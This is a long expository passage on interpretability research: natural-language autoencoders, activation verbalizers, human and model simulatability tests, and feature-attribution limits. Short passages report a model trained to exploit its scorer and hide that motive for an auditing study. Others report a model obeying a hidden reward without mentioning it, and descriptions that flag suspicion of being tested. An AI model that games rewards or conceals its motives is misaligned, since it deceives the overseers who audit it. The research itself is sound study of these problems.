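Fraser-Taliente and colleagues split descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations into claims about the input and had a smaller model check them against the text. The smaller model judged about 64 percent of claims about the general theme to be correct, 28 percent of claims that named a person or other entity, and 24 percent of claims about details such as quotations. False claims were usually related to the text. For a passage on Korean history, one description correctly gave the theme as records of the Joseon dynasty but also mentioned a chronicle that did not appear in the passage.

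The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. The researchers found two other, weak signs that a claim is true. True claims recur more often than false ones in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting a true claim harms reconstruction more on average, though this difference is unreliable for any single claim. These checks also cover only claims about the input, while the purpose of the method is to learn about the model's reasoning.

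### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested claims about the model's reasoning by editing some descriptions and observing the effect on the model. They gave Claude the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Claude normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the intervention worked only about half the time. Adding anything connected with mice might have had this effect, even if the model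 had not planned a rhyme.

In another experiment, Claude's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of Claude's activation and edited the activation to match, Claude gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to the activation. The edit contained no odd number for Claude to repeat, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. But the behaviour was fragile and did not appear in the public version of the model.

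The descriptions have also led researchers to causes they could confirm by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in another language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

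In a more systematic test, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor then had to discover this motive without seeing the training data. It succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with natural-language autoencoders, and in less than 3 percent with other tools. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer included particular odd habits of the model but not the motive behind them.

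The possibility that the model is being tested also comes up more often in the descriptions than in the model's own output. The descriptions mentioned it for 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and for less than 1 percent of real conversations. The researchers rewrote 11 sets of test questions to look more realistic, which lowered the rate or left it unchanged in every set. They conclude that the rate is useful for comparisons but does not measure how strongly the model suspects a test. In one simulation, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but descriptions from tokens right beside those statements did not mention the suspicion.

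### Starting from false descriptions

Claude writes the first descriptions without seeing an activation, so the trained verbalizer may learn to guess too. In a later experiment, researchers used Anthropic's published code on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, and changed only Claude's guesses. In one variant, they told Claude to replace its guesses with related but false statements. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fishing villages in Portugal. Another Claude model judged the resulting claims on 1,000 new texts and gave partial credit.

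| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By the end of training, the two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, but one's descriptions contained about eleven times as many true claims as the other's. Training also made the ordinary descriptions less accurate than they were at the start.

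This can happen because the loss compares only activations. Suppose the verbalizer writes "Portuguese fishing villages" whenever the activation represents Latin American crafts, and the reconstructor has learned to turn those words back into that activation. The reconstruction is then perfect even though the description is false. More generally, let V(h) be the verbalizer's description of an activation h, R(z) the reconstructor's activation for a description z, and π any rule that exchanges descriptions one for one. If the verbalizer writes π(V(h)) and the reconstructor applies π⁻¹ before reconstructing the activation, the result is R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h)). The loss is the same for every activation, whatever the new descriptions mean. Only the warm start and a penalty on large changes to the verbalizer's writing favour the ordinary meaning of the words.

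Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one kind of private code by shuffling the points in the descriptions, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the system was not hiding much information in the exact wording. But these changes preserve meaning. A sentence about Portuguese fishing villages is still about Portugal in French, so the test cannot detect a code built from consistent false statements.

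Training does remove some kinds of falsehood. In another version of the Qwen experiment, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. It disappeared from the verbalizer's descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. Because the sentence was the same for every activation, it took up space without helping the reconstructor tell them apart. False statements that vary with the text can help the reconstructor, so training can leave them in place.

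The false descriptions were partly true, which may also explain the result. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when told to invent everything, and that word helps the reconstructor considerably. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each guess, which described the last token, still reached 0.67.

The comparison covers only one small and fairly old model, with a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used for the same model. Most of the claims made by even the ordinary version were false, while the descriptions of Opus 4.6 were correct much more often with a lower fraction of variance explained, about 0.61. The rates of 7.6 and 0.7 percent are therefore weak evidence about larger models. The "true" claims were true of the text, which does not establish that they described the model's computation. But the argument about exchanged descriptions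 does not depend on the size of the model, so a high fraction of variance explained cannot by itself verify a description of any model.

Descriptions can also become more accurate about the input with little change in reconstruction. In an experiment on a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, a researcher added a reward for including names and numbers that appeared in the original text. The share of names and numbers in the descriptions that came from the text rose from 12 to 42 percent, while the variance explained rose only from 0.413 to 0.419. However, the reward may also train the verbalizer to quote the input instead of describing what the model does with it.

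### Whether a description adds anything to the input

Even a completely accurate description of the input would be of little use, because the researcher already has the input. *Some observations about NLA explanations* notes that the descriptions for open models are mostly about surface properties of the text, though those for Claude seem better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests they used to track description quality during training.

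In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in two earlier methods, Patchscopes and LIT. "Privileged" information is what someone can learn from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. Both methods insert activations from a target model into a second model, which then answers a question about them. Patchscopes needs no training when the two models are the same, while LIT trains the second model for the task. In a typical test, the target model reads a text that mentions a country, and the second model must name the country's currency.

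Li and colleagues added a control, in which the second model received the text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the control's average accuracy was 64 percent, the same as LIT's, compared with 38 percent for Patchscopes. With another model, Ministral, the control was more accurate than both. Good results on these questions therefore do not show that a method reads anything from the activations beyond what is in the text. The researchers also trained a model to recover the text from the activations, then answered the questions from the recovered text. This did about as well as LIT on most questions.

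To get information that only the target model had, the researchers invented people with invented countries, foods and games, and trained only the target model on these facts. Both methods scored zero on every kind of question, and began to give correct answers only after the researchers taught the second model the same facts. When the second model knew the facts and the target model did not, LIT still gave the correct answer 12 to 45 percent of the time, though those answers could not have come from the target model. Some of these scores are close to guessing, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but a faithful method should have scored zero.

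These results also bear on Anthropic's audit, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation and so already had that model's hidden knowledge in its weights. When a description mentioned the motive, the information may have come from the activation, the verbalizer's weights or both. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves suggest that training brought out knowledge the copy already had. An auditor can use the clue whatever its source, but the uncertainty about the source weakens the evidence that the descriptions faithfully report the activations.

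Some evidence suggests that these descriptions do draw on internal information. In Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, models trained to answer questions about activations did better than earlier methods on three of four auditing tasks. The tasks included uncovering secrets that further training had added to a target model, though the oracles had never trained on activations from the altered models. If the oracles did not know the secrets themselves, their answers must have come from the activations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) finds that models explain a target model's features better the more closely they resemble it. A model that learned to explain its own features needed only 0.8 percent of the training data to match a method that copies the labels of similar features. This suggests real access to internal information, but a similar model also shares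 much of the target's knowledge, which could explain the result too.

Li and colleagues propose a way to test whether the second model's answers come from the target model's activations or from the second model itself. A tester would collect questions that the two models answer differently on their own, then give the second model the target's activations and ask it those questions again. If its answers change to match the target's, they probably come from the activations. If they stay the same, the second model is describing itself.

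## Testing whether people can predict a model from an explanation

If interpretability means that people can consistently predict a model's outputs, an explanation should improve their predictions. Researchers can test this for any kind of explanation without access to the target model's internals, but the result depends heavily on how they set up the test. The person who makes the predictions, or a model in that person's place, is called the predictor.

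### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used two kinds of test. In forward simulation, a task from Doshi-Velez and Kim, the predictor forecasts the target model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor sees an input, the model's output and perhaps an explanation, then forecasts the output for an altered version of that input. For the bank's model, a forward test might use a new applicant. In a counterfactual test, the predictor might see that the model refused an applicant earning £30,000, then forecast its decision if she earned £45,000.

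Researchers need a condition without the explanation, because a predictor can score well without help from the explanation. If a model approves 80 percent of applicants, a predictor who always answers "approve" is right 80 percent of the time. A predictor can also work out the correct answer to a task and assume that an accurate model will give it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) formalizes this comparison. A predictor P knows the input x, the output y and the altered input x′, and first forecasts the model's output on x′, written P(x, y, x′). After receiving the explanation e, P makes a second forecast, P(x, y, e, x′). The effect of the explanation is the share of correct forecasts with it minus the share without it.

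An explanation can also reveal the output that people are asked to predict. "I refused the application because the debts are high" states the decision, so anyone who reads it can "predict" the refusal without learning anything about the model. A heatmap that marked the left side of an image for "yes" and the right side for "no" would also reveal the output. In forward tests, researchers therefore show people explanations for some inputs and test them on others, withholding explanations of the test inputs if these could reveal the output. In a counterfactual test, people can see the explanation while they make their prediction, because it concerns the original input and they already know the model's output for that input.

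### Five methods on reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal tested explanations of networks that did two tasks. One was to judge whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and the other was to judge from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared five methods:

- LIME fits a simple linear model to the target model's outputs on variations of the input, and lists the features with their weights.
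- Anchor finds a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output very probably stays the same.
- Prototype uses a network that classifies each input by its similarity to stored examples, and shows the most similar one.
- Decision boundary shows a series of edits that ends in a different output.
- Composite combines the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, predicted its outputs for new inputs, studied the same 16 examples with explanations, and then predicted the outputs for those new inputs again. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so participants could not predict its outputs well just by giving the right answers.

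Without explanations, participants were right 63 percent of the time on reviews and 71 percent on incomes. The table gives the change in percentage points after they received explanations. The last two columns regroup the same responses by type of test.

| Method | Reviews | Incomes | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
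| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these changes, only those for LIME on incomes and Prototype in the counterfactual test were statistically significant. Both estimates are imprecise, and the plausible range for LIME is about 2 to 20 points. Even if no method worked, we would expect one in 20 comparisons to pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance, so the two successes are tentative. Practice may also have contributed, because the round with explanations always came last. But the experiment was too small to rule out moderate benefits from the other methods.

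An explanation can fail to cover the input that people are asked about. In one example, the model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. Participants then had to predict the model's output for a version in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words had also changed. Anchor's rule covers only sentences that contain "bittersweet", so it implied nothing about the new one. The output changed to negative, and only 7 of 13 responses across all the methods were correct.

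Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The ratings were a poor guide to whether an explanation helped. On reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, a range that includes zero. Composite explanations were among the most highly rated but did not clearly improve forecasts.

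### A transparent model and its mistakes

Another way to help people predict a model is to show them the model itself. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. Participants used a model with either two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and saw either its weights or a black box. The models' rounded predictions were identical for the ordinary apartments in the test, so any difference between groups came from the presentation.

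People who saw the weights of the two-input model predicted its output best, while those who saw the weights of the eight-input model did worse than people who saw no weights. This supports Lipton's view that a linear model is not interpretable merely because it is linear. The two-input group's success is unsurprising, since they could have calculated the prediction from what was on the screen. Being better at predicting the model did not lead them to follow it more closely, although most people would have made better estimates if they had.

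The researchers then added an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so their predictions were far too high. People who saw the weights stayed closer to these mistaken predictions than people who saw a black box did. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

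The likely cause was too much information. In the fourth experiment, some people saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between clear and black-box models almost disappeared. People also corrected the clear models better when they made their own estimates before seeing the model. So a presentation can make a model easier to predict but its errors harder to notice, and a simulation test measures only the first effect.

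### Heatmaps of images

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six methods that produce heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the model. They recruited 1,150 people for three tasks. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted the outputs for seven new images without heatmaps. Different people took part in each condition, which avoided the practice effects possible in Hase and Bansal's design. Some saw no heatmaps. Others saw a control heatmap that highlighted whatever stood out in the image, regardless of the model, in case just seeing a heatmap made people pay more attention.

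The researchers measured usefulness as a ratio:

Utility = (accuracy after training with explanations) / (accuracy after training without them)

The first model was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. By the last session, people who had trained without heatmaps predicted the model correctly 62.9 percent of the time, compared with 84.1 percent for those who had seen heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM. The utility was therefore 84.1/62.9, or 1.34, where 1 means no benefit. People who had seen the control heatmaps were right 61.4 percent of the time, so attention alone does not explain the gain.

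On a second task, telling two families of leaves apart, people scored 78.6 percent without heatmaps and 86.3 percent with the best method. The third task used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the model had misclassified. None of the six methods significantly improved on the 58.8 percent that people scored without heatmaps.

Many researchers choose between heatmap methods using an automatic measure of faithfulness, which is how much the model's output falls when the most highlighted pixels are removed. Colin and colleagues found that this measure did not predict which methods helped people, and some of the least useful methods scored best. They suggest this is because a heatmap shows where the model's evidence is in an image but not what that evidence is. Snow behind an animal is easy to recognise once the heatmap highlights it, but a highlighted ear does not show which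 feature of the ear distinguishes one fox from the other. This explanation fits the results, but three tasks are too few to establish it.

### Experiments from 2026

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied faithfulness directly. They designed a classifier of curves, so they knew exactly which part of each curve determined the decision. Their heatmaps marked 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent of that part. Two hundred people practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the classifier's decisions on 20 more. The heatmaps stayed visible during the predictions because they marked a region without revealing the decision.

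Participants were less accurate when the heatmaps were 70 or 55 percent correct than when they were 100 percent correct, but accuracy did not differ clearly between 85 and 100 percent. Even with fully correct heatmaps, only some participants did much better than chance, and some of those described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it measures how much incorrect explanations reduce accuracy, not how much having an explanation helps.

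Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of a model. One group saw no explanation, and a second saw scores for the importance of each feature. A third saw a single altered house that would have changed the prediction, and a fourth saw a range of such alterations, for example "between 95 and 110 square metres" instead of "95 square metres". When participants later had to forecast the model's predictions without help, the four groups did not differ significantly.

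Röber and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ranges improve "model understanding". They base this on a different task, in which people saw the model's prediction and estimated the true price. People who had seen ranges also let the model decide more often. This was usually sensible, since the model made smaller errors than they did, but they did not do it because they could predict the model better.

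*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tests explanations written by the language model GPT-4. Twenty-eight people saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. There were 100 questions for each of seven kinds of follow-up, so the two-point gain in accuracy could be chance. Accuracy depended far more on the kind of follow-up than on the explanation. People were right more than 80 percent of the time when the follow-up only changed a word, such as "all" to "some", but 40 percent of the time or less when it reversed an assumption in the original question.

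Hong and Roth found that explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up. But some persuasive details led people to abandon correct forecasts. For instance, one participant read that mail carriers' work is less dangerous than some other jobs and used this to infer how GPT-4 would judge police officers.

The evidence from studies with people is therefore mixed. Explanations clearly help in some settings, such as exposing a model's reliance on snow, but in two of the recent studies people became more confident or reliant without clearly making better forecasts. There is especially little evidence about current language models. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that controlled studies with people are difficult to scale.

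### Precision and generality

A free-text explanation usually implies something about many inputs besides the one it explains. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed two measures of these implications. Precision is the share of counterfactual inputs for which the reader's inference matches the model's output:

precision = (1/n) Σ 1[h(x′) = M(x′)]

Here h(x′) is the output that the reader infers for the input x′, M(x′) is the model's actual output, and the bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The sum covers only the n inputs for which the explanation implies an answer. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly "because all birds can fly". A reader will infer that it also answers "yes" for sparrows, gulls, robins and penguins. If it answers "no" for penguins and "yes" for the rest, the precision is 3/4.

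Generality measures how varied these inputs are. It is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of inputs, so three questions with pairwise similarities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 give a generality of 0.4. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it applies to a wider range of questions. Without this second measure, an explanation that applied only to near-copies of the original question could score well.

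One example shows how a true explanation can mislead. GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco seldom eat pork for religious reasons. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly was not hard to find.

In the main experiment, language models generated ten follow-up questions for each explanation, and people judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied. Precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 percent for GPT-4. Explanations written before the answer were not clearly more precise than those written afterwards. When models had to justify answers they had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent, so the measure can detect bad explanations.

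Other people rated how plausible the explanations were, judging their factual correctness and logic. Among four explanations of the same question, the correlation between plausibility and precision averaged 0.01 to 0.02. Disagreement between raters does not explain this, since the correlation between different raters' scores was about 0.38. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not help people predict the model. Generality did not correlate with precision either.

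Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people would predict the answers without an explanation, so a precision of 80 percent does not show how much the explanation helped. People also filled gaps with their own knowledge. If a model gives the explanation "omnivores can use chopsticks" but wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores, people would predict "yes" for pigs, while the model could follow its explanation consistently and answer "no". This would count as a failure of the explanation. That is reasonable for someone who has to rely on the prediction, but it does not show that the explanation misreported the model's reasoning.

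### Summaries and medical advice

In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues adapted the measures to longer texts, because nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. They split each explanation into small pieces of information, such as "include the key event" or "include quotes". They then defined precision as the share of the expected pieces that appeared in the model's output for a new input. If an explanation implies four pieces and the new summary contains three, the explanation's precision is 0.75.

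| Task for GPT-4 Turbo | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.49–0.52 | 0.81–0.89 |
| Medical advice | 0.20–0.26 | 0.51–0.59 |

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that the method suits tasks that depend on skill better than those that depend on knowledge. A rule about summaries applies to almost any article, while advice about a blocked nose applies only to patients with similar symptoms. The procedure may explain part of the gap between the two tasks, since GPT-4 Turbo correctly split 96 percent of the summary explanations but only 57 percent of the medical ones. However, when the researchers gave the model its original explanation while it answered the new question, precision rose to 1, which suggests that the low medical scores mainly reflect advice that did not follow the explanation.

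The high scores for summaries are weak evidence that the explanations helped, because most readers would expect any competent summary to include the key event, with or without an explanation from the model. Here too, the precision score lacks a baseline showing what people would predict without the explanation.

### When attributions cannot beat guessing

A mathematical proof partly explains the mixed results for feature attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that some popular methods cannot reliably show how a model's output would change if one input changed slightly.

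The theorem covers methods with two properties. Let f be the model, x the input and φ₁, …, φₚ the attributions for its p features. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline:

φ₁ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here X is drawn from the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties.

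In an invented example, three models score loan applicants on income alone. The applicant earns £50,000, and the baseline is a person who earns £20,000. Each model's score follows straight lines between the values in the table. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the baseline person's score.

| Model | Score at £20,000 | Score at £40,000 | Score at £50,000 | Score at £60,000 | Attribution to income |
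|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| B | 4 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

Income has the same attribution in A and B, but a small raise would increase the applicant's score under A and reduce it under B. A and C behave identically for incomes between £40,000 and £60,000, yet their attributions differ. C also shows that a feature with an attribution of zero can still have an effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from attributions of zero that rules for admitting patients had no effect.

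Now suppose someone has to decide from the attributions alone whether the score rises or falls with income near £50,000. Let specificity be the probability of correctly answering "rises", and sensitivity the probability of correctly answering "falls", each for the least favourable model that behaves that way. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and always answering "rises" scores 1 and 0. No rule based on the attributions can make the two scores add up to more than 1. In the example, someone who sees an attribution of 6 and answers "rises" with probability r is right about A with probability r and about B with probability 1 − r, which add up to 1. The difficult part of the proof is showing that such a pair of models exists for any two local behaviours and any attribution.

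The proof requires some of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood, as £20,000 does here. It also requires a class of models rich enough that any behaviour near the input can occur together with different straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. The guarantee fails in the worst case, but attributions might still work for most models that people train.

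Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether explanations could be used to predict if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. On tabular data, simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

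The theorem does not apply in several cases. If the model is known to be linear, its attributions reveal its behaviour. The gradient, the slope of the output at the input, is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Anyone who can run the model many times can also test the changes directly. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten pixels for a hidden effect with over 90 percent sensitivity and no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate limit on attribution for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that attributing the output to whole groups can avoid this limit.

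The theorem is consistent with the experiments in which attributions helped. It does not cover LIME, the local method that helped Hase and Bansal's participants predict a model's outputs about incomes. It does cover Integrated Gradients, which significantly improved predictions about leaves in Colin and colleagues' study, but the task there was different. Participants saw heatmaps for several images and predicted the model's outputs for other natural images. The theorem concerns someone who has the attributions for one input and must infer how a small change to that input would affect the model's output.

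## Using models as predictors to test explanations at scale

Tests with people are slow and expensive. Colin and colleagues needed 1,150 participants to compare six heatmap methods on three tasks, and testing a new method or target model would require new participants. Many researchers now use a language model as the predictor instead. It can make thousands of predictions cheaply, so they can repeat the test after each change to an explanation method. But the result measures how much an explanation improves the language model's predictions, and the explanation might help a person more or less.

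### Replacing people with models

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is an early benchmark of this kind. It consists of yes-or-no questions on 12 safety-related topics, such as hiring decisions and harmful requests. The questions have no agreed right answer, so a predictor cannot succeed just by answering them correctly. For each new question, the predictor, GPT-4, was given ten similar questions and the target model's answers, with or without explanations of those answers.

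Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation of two small language models, including written reasons and Integrated Gradients. None reliably improved forecasts of the models' probability of answering "yes". Without explanations, the average gap between the forecast and actual probabilities was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With explanations, it was 0.09 to 0.10 for the first model and 0.08 to 0.10 for the second.

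This could have meant that GPT-4 cannot use explanations. To test this, the researchers built an artificial linear model and wrote accurate explanations of it. A rough description of which phrases mattered reduced the gap from 0.54 to 0.30, and a list of the model's weights reduced it to 0.16. GPT-4 can therefore use a good explanation, at least of a simple model.

Ten people also made forecasts for a sample of the questions, and overall no kind of explanation clearly helped them either. But some explanations helped people forecast hiring decisions, where GPT-4 did equally well without them. GPT-4 was better than people at almost every kind of forecast. If a model predicts well without explanations, testing them on that model can miss a benefit to people. Mills and colleagues recommend their benchmark only as a supplement to human studies.

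How much explanations improve a model's predictions is a poor estimate of how much they improve people's. In Hong and Roth's study, GPT-4's explanations raised people's accuracy by only two percentage points. When two language models made the predictions, explanations from GPT-4 and two other target models raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by about 31 points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. The procedure also differed, since the models could decline to guess, which probably counted as an error, while people always had to guess. Still, on the questions that both answered, a model's forecasts matched people's only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for two coin tosses.

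### Normalized simulatability gain

A raw gain in accuracy is hard to compare between tests, because a predictor that is already right 95 percent of the time can gain at most five points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible. Let A₀ be the share of correct forecasts without the explanation and A₁ the share with it. The gain is A₁ − A₀. Since A₁ cannot exceed 1, the largest possible gain is 1 − A₀, and the normalized simulatability gain is

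NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Suppose a predictor forecasts 70 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 79 with them. The gain is 0.79 − 0.70 = 0.09 and the room for improvement was 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, so the normalized gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. This is a net reduction of 9 errors out of 30, and the explanations may have corrected 12 forecasts and spoiled 3. A rise from 90 to 93 also gives 0.30, and a fall from 70 to 61 gives −0.30. The measure becomes unstable when the predictor does well without explanations. One more correct forecast in 100 adds about 0.03 if accuracy without explanations is 0.70, but 0.20 if it is 0.95.

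Mayne and colleagues applied the measure to 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used seven datasets, each describing cases such as heart patients, bank customers or moral dilemmas. The target model answered a question about one case, such as whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. The predictor then forecast the target model's answer about a second case, first without the explanation and then with it. Both cases came from the same dataset and, in most datasets, differed in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. They used 7,000 such pairs and averaged the results of five predictors.

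Explanations improved the average forecast for every target model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalized gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent, so even for the model with the largest gain, explanations removed only about a third of the errors. These gains also varied by dataset, from 6 percent for moral dilemmas to 43 percent for diabetes. For some combinations of model and dataset, explanations made no clear difference or made forecasts worse.

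No explanation can make forecasts perfect if the target model gives different answers on different runs. The researchers estimated that an ideal predictor, which always predicted the model's most likely answer, would achieve a normalized gain of 78 percent for one model and 91 percent for another. The explanations achieved about 35 percent for both, so random variation accounts for only part of the shortfall.

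Some failures are also not visible in the averages. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 15 percent of cases for the smallest model and 6 to 9 percent for the larger commercial ones. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

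These failures did not generally indicate hidden prejudice. In the income-prediction task, highly misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant information. In the loan experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues, the written reasons did conceal the effect of religion. The two findings are compatible because an average over many cases can miss a small bias.

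A better forecast doesn't show that the target model has reported its own reasoning, since any sensible argument for the same answer might help. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one that had been written by a model from a different family, such as GPT-5 instead of Claude 4.5, and that defended the same answer. The normalized gain fell in every family of models, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points:

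| Family of target models | Own explanations | Other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations by other models produced 88 to 95 percent of the gain, so most of it came from information an outsider could supply. The rest need not come from introspection either. A model that tends to give weight to age when judging patients may also tend to mention age when writing about them, without any access to how it reached a particular answer.

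### CHIVE: unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations

A patient's record in these datasets has only a few features, so it is easy to list what might have influenced the answer. In a conversation with a chatbot, almost any phrase could have mattered. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated system called CHIVE to find and test explanations in such conversations. It has four steps:

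1. **Sample.** The target model responds 30 times to each of several thousand prompts or more, mostly from real conversations.
2. **Screen.** A second model, the investigator, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 percent of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a response shows the behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways. For each version, the target model gives 30 new responses, and another model uses the yes-or-no question to count how often the behaviour occurs.
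4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With a max of 10 and a min of 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, and with "upper" and "lower" it appeared in about 57 percent. The investigator concluded that Gemma relied on what the names suggested instead of the arithmetic.

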